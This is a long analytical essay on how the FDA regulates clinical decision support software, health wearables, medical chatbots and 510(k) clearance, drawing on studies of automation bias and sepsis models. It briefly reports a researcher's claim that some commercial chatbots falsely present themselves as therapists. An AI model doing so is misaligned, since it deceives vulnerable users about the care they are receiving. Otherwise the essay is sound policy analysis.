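On January 6, 2026, the FDA replaced the 2022 guidance and moved the urgency limit to the fourth condition. It reissued the document on January 29 to delete two leftover references to urgency. The law firm Covington (2026) concludes that the overall approach to time-critical software stayed the same. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, but the guidance mentions AI only as one method a developer might describe.

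The revision loosened the policy in three ways:

- **Single recommendations.** Software that gives one specific answer still fails the third condition. But if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce its rules.
- **Risk scores.** The FDA deleted its 2022 statement that a risk score counts as a specific output, and it listed several risk scores among the products it will leave alone.
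- **Disclosure.** Developers should still describe the inputs, data, methods and validation results. They can now summarize their general approach at a level of detail that suits the user, and the FDA warns them against overloading clinicians with information.

Lawyers have read the first change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) says that software with a single recommendation can now count as a non-device. But under the guidance, such software is still a device, which the FDA has chosen not to regulate. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, ask why the FDA didn't change its reading of the law instead, and note that its current approach lets it reverse that choice later.

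Covington points out that the FDA hasn't defined "clinically appropriate." The standard is also circular, because someone has to rule out the other options to know that only one is appropriate, and the software may have gotten that step wrong. A doctor who sees a list can notice that the second option fits better, but with only one answer on the screen, the doctor has to think of the alternative without help.

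| Version | What the clinician should be able to see | One specific answer | Urgent decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 draft | Public sources, enough to reach the same recommendation alone | Allowed in several examples | Allowed in at least one example |
| 2019 draft | Plain-language account of the data and logic | Allowed in some examples | Device if the output prompts immediate action |
| 2022 final | Account of the inputs, logic, data and validation | Device | Device |
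| 2026 final | Similar account, in less detail | Device, but rules not enforced if only one option is appropriate | Device |

The FDA made these changes without asking for public comment first, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size. Anyone can still send comments, but the FDA may not act on them until it next revises the document. The agency had collected 67 comments on the 2019 draft, and the final version still surprised the industry.

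Gonzalez and Newberger agree that the FDA has sometimes been too strict with low-risk software, but they worry that it may have put innovation ahead of patient safety. Risk scores and likely diagnoses that haven't been properly validated, they argue, can endanger patients. The FDA recommends that developers describe their validation studies to clinicians, but it doesn't have to review those studies before the product goes on sale, and doctors can't easily tell when a study was weak or missing.

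### One heart score, two time frames

The FDA illustrates the new policy with software that predicts a patient's risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test for BNP, a hormone that rises when the heart is under strain. The FDA will not regulate this software unless it predicts the risk for the next 24 hours. Faruq and Deoras (2026), two FDA officials, explain in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* that the 24-hour version fails the condition on independent review. The FDA would also regulate the software if it used genetic variants with no established relevance, because they aren't accepted medical information.

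Gonzalez and Newberger couldn't tell where the line falls between "future" and "24 hours." Other examples narrow it down a little. The FDA won't enforce its rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days after a lung transplant. But it intends to regulate software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need to go to the hospital, and it calls that decision time-critical without giving a time frame.

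The distinction makes more sense if the danger is that the doctor has no time to think than if the danger is that the score is wrong. A hospital finds out within a day whether patients with high 24-hour scores had heart attacks. A clinic that uses a long-term score may not find out for years, and by then many of its patients will have moved or changed doctors. Doctors are therefore less likely to discover errors in the long-term score, although there is still good reason to regulate the 24-hour score because an error in it can kill a patient within a day.

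### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better if they get antibiotics early. Epic Systems, which makes the record software in many American hospitals, developed a model that repeatedly calculates a sepsis score from the data in a patient's record. Many hospitals adopted it without FDA clearance and before outsiders had published much about how well it worked.

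Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, compared the scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of them. The researchers counted a score of 6 or more as an alert, which was within the range that Epic recommended. The model caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases and raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays. For every 1,000 admissions, that works out as follows:

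| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 22 | 159 | 181 |
| No alert | 44 | 775 | 819 |
| Total | 66 | 934 | 1,000 |

Only about one alert in eight was right. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, or about 5 per 1,000 admissions, so staff would have had to respond to roughly 38 alerts to find one such patient.

Kamran, Tjandra, Heiler and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model's scores gave clinicians information they didn't already have. They compared pairs of patients, one with sepsis and one without, and checked how often the patient with sepsis had the higher score. This happened in 87 percent of pairs when they used scores from the whole hospital stay, but in only 53 percent when they used scores from before a clinician had ordered a blood culture.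 Chance alone would give 50 percent. The model seems to have been picking up signs that the staff already suspected an infection, so a doctor who treated a high score as a second opinion was partly relying on the staff's existing suspicion.

The alerts may still have helped in some places. In *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration Using a Provider and Pharmacist Facing Sepsis Early Warning System in the Emergency Department* (2022), Tarabichi, Cheng, Bar-Shain and colleagues randomized 598 emergency patients. For one group, Epic's sepsis alerts went to doctors and pharmacists. Those patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, against 3.0 hours with ordinary care, and they spent more days alive and out of the hospital. The trial was small and took place in one emergency department, with a pharmacist helping to respond. But it measured patient outcomes, and its results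 favor the alerts, unlike the accuracy evidence from Michigan.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model. Casey Ross reported in the health news outlet STAT that the new version used a more standard definition of when sepsis begins and relied less on doctors' antibiotic orders, and that Epic now advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training may well make the model more accurate, but it also makes a good result at one hospital weaker evidence that the model will work at another. Hospitals can also buy Prenosis's Sepsis ImmunoScore, a sepsis test that the FDA reviewed and authorized through its De Novo pathway in April 2024.

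Under the FDA's current interpretation, a sepsis alert is clearly a device. Its guidance gives the example of software that detects stroke or sepsis from a patient's data and alerts a clinician, and the FDA says such software fails both the third and fourth conditions. But guidance isn't binding, and the FDA would have to act against a company to remove its product from hospitals.

### Watson for Oncology

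IBM's Watson for Oncology used details from a cancer patient's record to sort possible treatments into those to recommend, consider or avoid, with links to supporting literature. IBM sold it without FDA clearance, though some accounts describe it as cleared.

On paper, Watson fits the exclusion fairly well. It gave doctors a list of options, it didn't read scans, and a doctor planning chemotherapy usually has days to think. The problem is the basis for its advice. Ross and Swetlitz (2017) found in *IBM pitched its Watson supercomputer as a revolution in cancer care* that the recommendations came from training by doctors at one hospital, Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York. Their follow-up article the next year described internal IBM documents that reported "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and showed that the training relied on a small number of invented cases. In one test, Watson suggested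 that a lung cancer patient with severe bleeding receive a drug that can cause serious bleeding. The hospital said the case was hypothetical and no patient had received the treatment.

A doctor who followed Watson's links would have read real studies, but those studies hadn't produced the ranking. Under the 2017 draft, this alone would probably have made Watson a device, because the doctor couldn't have reached the same ranking from public sources. Under the 2026 guidance, the outcome depends on what IBM disclosed. The FDA accepts an "expert panel" as a basis for recommendations, so IBM might have kept Watson from being classed as a device by saying plainly that a few doctors at one hospital had trained it on made-up patients. In a similar FDA example, software that ranks depression treatments is a device because it doesn't give doctors the full studies or identify the ones that best match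 the patient.

The safeguard would probably have worked for the bleeding patient, because most oncologists would have spotted that error at once. Subtler errors, such as ranking the second-best drug first, are much harder to catch.

### Do clinicians catch the errors?

The argument for leaving this software alone needs four things to be true:

1. Clinicians have time to review the basis for a recommendation, and they do it.
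2. Reviewing the basis reveals when the recommendation is wrong.
3. Clinicians who would have been right on their own don't give in to the software.
4. Their own judgment stays sharp while they use it.

The FDA claims that urgency makes automation bias worse, but Cooley points out that its only citation is a 2004 aeronautics paper. In a later medical study, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach et al., 2025), 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumor cells in tissue images, with and without AI advice. The advice improved their performance overall, but in 7 percent of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. Time pressure didn't make this more common, though it seemed to make the errors larger. This weakly supports the FDA's claim and suggests that giving doctors more time won't remove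 the problem.

Clinicians also ignore software, especially when it interrupts them often. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. Many of those overrides were justified, but a doctor who dismisses nearly every alert isn't reviewing the reasons for each one.

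The most direct test I know of whether clinicians can spot a wrong answer from an AI is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues, 2023). The researchers showed 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with sudden breathing failure and asked for a diagnosis. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. Some of the AI models in the study were deliberately biased, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Some clinicians also saw an explanation, which was a chest X-ray highlighting the areas that had influenced the model.

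| AI advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, and that difference wasn't statistically significant. If a hospital used a mix of such models without explanations, the average benefit would disappear once about one model in five was this biased (2.9 ÷ 14.2). With explanations, it would disappear at about one in three. Explanations therefore add some safety, but it still matters how often the software is wrong, and a company doesn't have to show the FDA its error rate if the software isn't a device.

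This study may not apply here, because software that reads X-rays is a device anyway and a highlighted patch on an image is a poor explanation. A statement like "This guideline recommends this drug for patients with kidney disease" is much easier to check. I think the safeguard therefore works best for the simple, rule-based tools that Congress probably had in mind. It is weakest for machine-learning models, whose developers can describe the training data but often can't give a doctor a verifiable reason for a particular answer.

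In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen, Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 percent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did much better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 percent to 46 percent.

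Training doctors to be skeptical may not fix this either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali, Khawaja and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's suggestions on six cases, but for half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. That group scored 73 percent on diagnostic reasoning, against 85 percent for the other group. The gap overstates the harm done by the errors, because the comparison group got good advice rather than none.

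Doctors can also be too reluctant to accept software's advice. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo, Hom and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76 percent, compared with 74 percent for those with only the usual resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Here the clinician's review got in the way of good advice. If software keeps improving, this problem will grow, and the law's assumption that the doctor corrects the software will look stranger.

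Doctors can't check software against their own judgment if using the software wears that judgment down. Budzyń, Romańczyk, Kitala and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked at colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers started using AI to find polyps. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of patients before the change and 22.4 percent after it. The study wasn't randomized, and the patients or the workload may have changed in the meantime. But all of the doctors were experienced, and the drop appeared within months.

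## Intended use, wellness products and medical chatbots

The exclusion for decision support relies on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes, so it doesn't cover watches, phone apps and chatbots that give health information directly to the public. Most of these products stay outside the FDA's rules because their makers don't claim a medical purpose.

### What the maker says it's for

Whether a product is a device depends partly on its intended use, which federal regulations define as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the labeling. The FDA can judge that intent from the labels and advertisements, what the salespeople say, and how the company designed and sells the product, without having to find out what anyone at the company was thinking.

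Intended use determines whether the FDA reviews a fingertip oxygen meter. The agency reviews meters sold for medical use but not those sold to pilots and athletes, even if the two work the same way. During the Covid-19 pandemic, many people bought the second kind to find out whether their lungs were failing.

The intended-use rule makes sense because almost anything can have a medical use, and the FDA can't regulate every kitchen thermometer just because somebody might check a fever with it. The rule also requires companies that claim more to provide more evidence. But a company can avoid having to prove anything by claiming less, without changing the product.

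### Blood pressure on the wrist

WHOOP makes a fitness band that estimates the wearer's blood pressure. The company presented this as a wellness feature, and the FDA has long had a policy of leaving low-risk wellness products alone. But in July 2025 the agency sent WHOOP a warning letter. It argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, and that the feature was therefore a device regardless of how the company described it.

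This reasoning is understandable, because a blood pressure reading seems to have few uses besides showing whether the pressure is too high. But weight is tied just as closely to obesity, and manufacturers don't file a 510(k) for bathroom scales. Gonzalez and Newberger thought the FDA had invented the idea of an inherent association and was on weak legal ground.

Six months later the FDA reversed itself. Its January 2026 general wellness guidance allows products to estimate blood pressure, blood oxygen, blood glucose or heart rate variability without review, as long as the sensor is non-invasive and the maker intends the numbers only for wellness. The product can't claim to replace an authorized device or guide medical treatment. If its numbers look like the ones doctors use, the maker has to validate them but can use its own testing. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk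 General Wellness Devices* (2026) adds that microneedle glucose sensors remain devices because they pierce the skin.

Here is how the guidance would treat several versions of a wearable:

| What the maker sells | Treatment under the 2026 guidance |
|---|---|
| A validated blood pressure estimate, charted against sleep and stress | Wellness product, no FDA review |
| The same, with a notice that seeing a health professional may be helpful | Wellness product, no FDA review |
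| The same, with a notice that the reading is abnormal | Device |
| The same estimate, advertised as a way to monitor hypertension | Device |

The sensor and the algorithm could be identical in all four rows. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome the clarity, partly because the FDA had told small companies that asked for advice that their products were devices, while large companies sold similar features freely. But they find the guidance inconsistent. It allows validated clinical values in one place and rules out clinical thresholds in another, and they expect people to be confused by an app that suggests seeing a doctor but can't explain why.

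A warning is probably the most useful feature a wearable could offer someone with dangerously high blood pressure, and it would also bring the device under FDA review. That makes some sense, because people act on warnings and a false one can harm them. But people also act on numbers shown without a warning. Someone whose wearable shows a reassuring reading every morning may skip the check-up that would have found the problem, and the FDA will not have reviewed how often the wearable is wrong.

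### Chatbots that don't claim to be doctors

ChatGPT and Claude will discuss a rash, a lab result or a drug interaction, but their makers sell them as general-purpose tools. According to MedTech Dive, commercial chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview. The FDA says it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices."

In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output* (npj Digital Medicine, 2025), Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter tested whether chatbots behave like medical devices. They gave GPT-4 and Llama-3 the FDA's criteria for decision support that doesn't count as a device and told the models to stay within them. In some runs they also supplied the FDA's examples. They then described patients in several areas of medicine and asked first about preventive care, then about an emergency.

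On the preventive questions, the models' final answers all stayed within the criteria. In the emergencies, all of GPT-4's answers and 52 percent of Llama-3's were device-like, for example because they suggested a specific diagnosis or treatment for an urgent problem. Adding the FDA's examples didn't reduce the overall rate of device-like answers.

The study was small and both models are now old, but it does show that instructions in a prompt didn't keep these models within the limits for unregulated software. The researchers judged the device-like advice clinically appropriate, although some of it, such as giving intravenous antibiotics, was useful only to a trained clinician. A chatbot that refused to discuss a suspected heart attack wouldn't obviously be safer.

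Whether a chatbot is legally a medical device depends on what its maker intends, so its output doesn't settle the question. A company could know that millions of people ask its chatbot about their symptoms and still say it isn't selling medical advice. The FDA could reply that the chatbot's design is evidence of intent, especially if the company trained the model to answer health questions well. As far as the public record shows, the agency hasn't made this argument against a general-purpose chatbot. The wellness guidance wouldn't protect such a chatbot very well, since telling someone to go to the emergency room clearly guides medical action.

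The quality of a chatbot's advice also depends on the people asking. Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases, no better than a control group that used whatever sources they normally would. People left out important details or missed the right suggestion in the conversation. Testing only the models would have revealed very few of these problems.

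The intended-use rule is harder to apply to mental health chatbots. Nearly a quarter of language model users in one study said they had used a model for mental health, MedTech Dive reports. William Agnew, an AI ethics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in November 2025 that some commercial chatbots falsely claim to be therapists. The FDA could treat that claim as evidence of intended use if a salesperson made it, but it's less clear what happens when a model generates the claim during a conversation and the company denies it in its terms of service.

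Companies that want to sell medical products have reason to stay near this line. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at the firm Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space," for instance by handling paperwork. In 2024, the glucose sensor company Dexcom added a generative AI feature that gives users personalized wellness recommendations, and said it didn't need to submit the feature to the FDA.

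The Department of Health and Human Services told the same outlet that the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none that used generative AI. That seems to conflict with *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) by Innolitics, a consulting firm that prepares FDA submissions, which says that in December 2025 the agency cleared an UpDoc device that uses a language model. The two accounts may just define generative AI differently, because Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational model wrapped around a fixed protocol that makes the decisions.

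### Judging software the way we judge doctors

On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and asked for comments by October 19. This is a very early step. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and that the main guidance followed years later.

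The FDA proposes to judge a product's risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, in four steps:

1. It gives information without directing anyone, such as a heart risk score.
2. It directs someone to act, such as telling a patient to go to the emergency room.
3. It acts itself, under a clinician's supervision.
4. It acts on its own.

The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong answer could cause. Recommending hydrocortisone for poison ivy is low on this axis, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose is high, even though both are only advice. The two axes trade off. Without supervision, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

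Wording matters much less here than in the wellness guidance. In the FDA's view, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make an instruction less directive, and a conversation that begins with general information can become directive. The FDA may also rate tools for patients as riskier than tools for professionals, because patients are less able to spot a bad answer. It counts too much caution as an error, as well as too little, so a chatbot that sends everyone to the emergency room would also do badly.

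But all of this applies only to software that is already a device. Covington notes that the FDA didn't say which generative AI functions are devices, or how the grid relates to classes I, II and III. A general-purpose chatbot could fall in the highest-risk part of the grid and still escape review because of its intended use.

For software that does need review, the FDA is considering what it calls a competency-based approach. Developers usually test software on a representative sample of inputs, but a chatbot can receive almost any input. Similarly, no exam can cover every patient a doctor will meet, so medical schools and licensing boards test doctors' knowledge, supervise their practice and reassess them later.

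Testing the software would begin with benchmarking, which is done at large scale without patients. Testers would check, among other things, whether the software recognizes emergencies, expresses uncertainty, calculates doses correctly and answers consistently when someone rephrases a question. They would test the finished product, not the underlying model alone.

The next step would be what the FDA calls clinical confirmation, and the method would depend on the risk. The developer might test the software on old patient records, run it silently in a clinic without affecting anyone's care, have actors play patients, have clinicians grade its handling of real cases, or run a prospective study. The FDA doesn't expect to require a prospective study every time.

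The analogy with doctors is limited because an exam tells us less about a model than about a medical student. This is partly because we know what else a student who can pass is likely to know, whereas a model may answer exam questions brilliantly and then fail on something no student would get wrong. The results from Bean and colleagues suggest that tests with realistic users should be given a lot of weight, and the actors would help with such tests.

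The choice of whom the software has to match also matters. Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026) quotes two options from the paper, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice." The panel is the stricter choice for most tasks, but neither option measures whether patients get better. For a patient who can't get an appointment, the realistic alternative may be no clinician at all, so software slightly worse than the median could still help.

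### Less proof before sale, more checking after

The most important question the FDA raises in the paper is whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale if the company monitors it closely afterward. The company might repeat the benchmarks periodically, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. Innolitics, whose clients would save money on studies, argues strongly for this approach. It says a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted.

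Suppose a chatbot makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 2,000 conversations. A study of 500 conversations before sale would have about a 78 percent chance of finding none. If the chatbot then handles 200,000 conversations a month, it would make about 100 dangerous errors in that time, and clinicians who review 1 percent of the conversations should expect to see one of them. Innolitics is right that a small study can miss a serious problem, but light monitoring after sale could also miss most of the errors, which would then occur in conversations with real patients.

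Groups also disagree about who should monitor AI devices in use. Healthcare Dive reports that when the FDA asked in an earlier consultation how to track these devices, patients wanted stronger reporting, medical groups wanted manufacturers to be responsible for monitoring, and device companies preferred the existing rules. Many developers build on another company's model, which can change without their asking. The FDA has therefore suggested that model companies could voluntarily file confidential information about their models for device makers to refer to in their own applications.

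In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) doubts that the FDA's device center will readily accept data collected after sale in place of some proof before it. The center has offered to do so in earlier guidance, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant in practice.

### Business, doctors and lawyers respond

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), the country's largest business lobby, supports the two axes but wants the FDA to use them only to decide how much evidence a product needs, leaving a device's class and route to market to existing law. The Chamber also wants clear criteria with worked examples, since two companies could now place the same product in different spots on the grid. It warns that if a small difference in position leads to a big difference in requirements, companies will design products to fall on the easier side of a line instead of reducing risk.

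That last argument is a good one, and it applies even more to the line the Chamber wants to keep. The Chamber asks the FDA to decide first whether a product is a device, and a company whose product is not a device has no device requirements to meet. That probably creates a bigger incentive than anything on the grid.

The Chamber also objects to the word "competency," which it thinks implies a general, human-like ability. It would rather test products on specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognizing when to refer the patient. The two approaches may not differ much, because the FDA's benchmarks cover many of the same tasks. But the Chamber has a point that a product that passes a competency test might get more trust than it deserves outside the tasks tested.

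Critics on the other side worry about what the FDA left out. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a nonprofit for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots and AI companions whether or not companies market them for health, which would amount to dropping intended use as the test. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, considers commercial chatbots one of the more dangerous health uses of generative AI. She likes the FDA's focus on monitoring and thinks vendors should keep their products working well, which in her experience they don't always do.

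Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reported that groups representing hospitals and doctors similarly asked the FDA to hold developers accountable for the safety of these devices. The groups argued that developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 comments in all, with a wide range of advice.

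It's also unclear whether the FDA could do all this under current law. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* leaves that question aside. Lenz thinks the proposals for testing before sale fit the existing process, but the ones for monitoring might need new authority. Under the current quality rules, a company has to recheck a released product when it changes the design, but a generative model can get worse without anyone changing it. Other lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's job, according to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*. States license doctors, so a federal license for software that practices medicine would conflict with the long-standing division between state and federal responsibilities.

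### Utah lets software prescribe

Utah has acted on the state's side of that division. It first allowed one company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs that treat chronic conditions. On October 5, 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). Renewing a prescription is easier in one way, because a doctor has already chosen the drug.

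Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after the fact until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. On the FDA's grid, the software would move from supervised to independent action, while the consequences of a mistake would stay fairly mild.

This is a sensible way to build evidence, but the samples are small. If the physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. That rate may be good enough for acne cream, but it would be far too high for a drug that can kill. The reviewers' approval may also partly reflect automation bias. The stages Becker's describes have no comparison group, so the pilot can show whether doctors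 agree with the software but not whether patients' skin clears up better or worse than it would after an ordinary visit.

Utah also can't change the federal definition of a device. Software that picks a drug for a particular patient has a medical purpose on any ordinary reading, and after the first stage no clinician reviews its choice before the patient gets the drug. A state can relax its own rules about who may prescribe, but the FDA could still decide that the software is a device.

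## Substantial equivalence and chains of predicates

If software counts as a device, its maker usually looks for a predicate and files a 510(k). Of the 168 machine-learning devices that the FDA authorized in 2024, 159 took this route, according to *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). A new device only has to match its predicate, so the standard it must meet depends largely on how good that predicate was.

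### Five questions

The FDA explained in 2014 how its reviewers decide. They ask, in order:

1. Is the predicate legally on the market? Almost any class I or class II device will do, however old, unless the FDA forced it off the market or a court found it misbranded or adulterated.
2. Do the two devices have the same intended use? If not, the 510(k) fails.
3. Do they have the same technological characteristics, such as materials, design, energy source and software? If so, they are equivalent and the review can end.
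4. If the technology differs, do the differences raise different questions of safety and effectiveness? If so, the 510(k) fails.
5. If they don't, are the company's test methods acceptable, and do the results show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate?

If a device fails on the second or fourth question, its maker has to try De Novo or PMA instead. If it fails only on the last question, the maker can resubmit with better data.

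The company whose software looks for cardiac amyloidosis in ECGs might have a competitor that already sells software for flagging another disease of the heart muscle. The two products may have the same intended use even though the diseases differ, because in a 510(k) the term means a device's general purpose. The FDA treats a metal plate for breaks in the middle of a long bone and one for breaks at the ends as having the same intended use. But it found a different intended use when the maker of a surgical tool cleared for destroying heart tissue wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Surgeons would have had to burn a maze of lines into the heart, and only a study of patients could show whether that helped.

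The amyloidosis company would argue that its software does the same job as its competitor's, flagging heart disease for a cardiologist. The FDA could reply that amyloidosis is much rarer than the disease the competitor's software detects, so a larger share of the flags will be false.

On the fourth question, the FDA looks for a significant concern that didn't apply to the predicate. One of its examples is a laser for dissecting embryos, compared with a mechanical tool for the same job. The laser heats the embryo, which wasn't a concern with the mechanical tool, so the 510(k) fails.

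Whether new software raises different questions of safety and effectiveness from its predicate depends on how broadly the reviewer words those questions. If the predicate follows rules that engineers wrote and the new program is a neural network, "How often does it miss the disease?" applies to both, but "Does it fail on patients unlike those in its training data?" mainly concerns the neural network. The FDA has cleared many AI devices against predicates without AI, so it must often have chosen the broader wording.

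Reviewers rarely reject a device for its technology. *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), a review the FDA commissioned from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body, examined decisions on class II and III devices from fiscal years 2005 to 2007. About 15 percent of the devices had new technological characteristics, and the FDA found 99.5 percent of those substantially equivalent. The 99.5 percent figure overstates how easy the process is, because companies can withdraw a weak submission before the FDA rules on it. In 2015 the FDA found 85 percent of the 510(k)s it accepted for review substantially equivalent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Medical Devices*.

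Testing comes last, and the FDA asks for the least evidence it needs. Reviewers first consider whether a description of the device is enough. If it isn't, they consider laboratory tests (which include checking that software works as designed), then animal studies, and finally a study in people. In 2014 the FDA's main device office was requesting clinical data for fewer than 10 percent of 510(k)s. The next section covers what AI companies have submitted.

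A company can't cite one predicate for a device's intended use and another, with a different use, for its technology. But it can cite several predicates with the same use, and it can add a harmless feature, such as a thermometer on a urinary catheter.

### A temporary bridge

In 1976 Congress let devices already on sale stay on the market until the FDA called for proof that they worked. Their makers would then have had the market to themselves while newcomers went through premarket approval (PMA). To prevent this, and to get improvements to patients quickly, Congress let new devices be sold without PMA if they were substantially equivalent to the old ones, according to the Supreme Court's decision in *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996).

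Congress didn't define "substantially equivalent." Congressional auditors at the GAO concluded in 1988 that the legislative history supported more than one reading. A House committee had written that the term wasn't meant to be limited to identical devices. The FDA quoted that passage in its 1986 guidance, *Premarket Notification Review Program*.

The device industry helped shape the wording. O'Reilly (2019), a lawyer for Procter & Gamble, which sold disposable hospital drapes, was the most junior member of the industry's negotiating team and describes the talks in *Left to Our Own Devices, What Did We Get Wrong?*. The team mainly wanted to avoid anything like the drug approval process, which it saw as slow, expensive and secretive. O'Reilly recalls substantial equivalence as a "temporary bridge" between old devices and new ones. The negotiators expected most devices to reach the market through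 decisions about which class each type belonged in, and they thought companies would often petition to change those classes. This is one participant's memory more than forty years later, but the structure of the law supports it.

Under the 1976 plan, a 510(k) mostly settled a new device's class, and other rules were supposed to protect patients. The FDA would write performance standards for class II devices and call in the old class III devices and their equivalents for full review. It did very little of either, mainly because it lacked money and staff. As a result, a new heart valve or pacemaker lead could enter the market on the same showing of substantial equivalence as a bandage.

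The FDA took an average of 1,200 hours to review a PMA and 20 hours to review a 510(k). By 1983, companies had introduced about 1,100 class III devices since the law passed, nearly 1,000 of them through findings of substantial equivalence.

The FDA also began to accept chains of predicates, in which device C could be equivalent to device B, which was equivalent to device A, which was on sale before 1976. In 1990 Congress wrote the FDA's broad reading of equivalence into law and dropped the need to trace the chain back. A company could now cite almost any device on the market, except one that had come through PMA and stayed in class III. Congress also gave the FDA more flexible "special controls" for class II and told it to deal with the old class III devices, which it still hadn't finished doing in April 2011.

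### Lora Lohr's pacemaker

In October 1982 the device company Medtronic notified the FDA that it planned to sell a new pacemaker lead, the wire that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA found the lead substantially equivalent about a month later. Lora Lohr, a Florida woman, received a pacemaker with one of these leads in 1987. The pacemaker failed in 1990, and she needed emergency surgery. Her doctor thought a defect in the lead was the likely cause.

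When Lohr sued, Medtronic argued that federal device law blocked her state-law claims, partly because the FDA's finding of equivalence amounted to a federal requirement about the lead's design. The Supreme Court disagreed. It adopted the lower court's description of the process as "focused on equivalence, not safety," and noted that nobody had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety or effectiveness under the 1976 law. The FDA had told Medtronic in a letter that it would be breaking the law if it implied that the agency had approved the device.

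Lohr could therefore continue her lawsuit. In 2008, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, the Court blocked similar claims over a device with premarket approval because the FDA had reviewed that device's safety. A company that takes the easier route gives up some protection from lawsuits, which partly makes up for the lighter review.

The FDA cleared Lohr's lead in 1982, though, and has asked harder questions since. It said in 2014 that safety and effectiveness underlie every 510(k) decision. Substantial equivalence is still the legal test, but a reviewer deciding whether new technology is "as safe and effective" as old technology can ask for evidence of safety and effectiveness.

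### The 2011 recommendation to replace it

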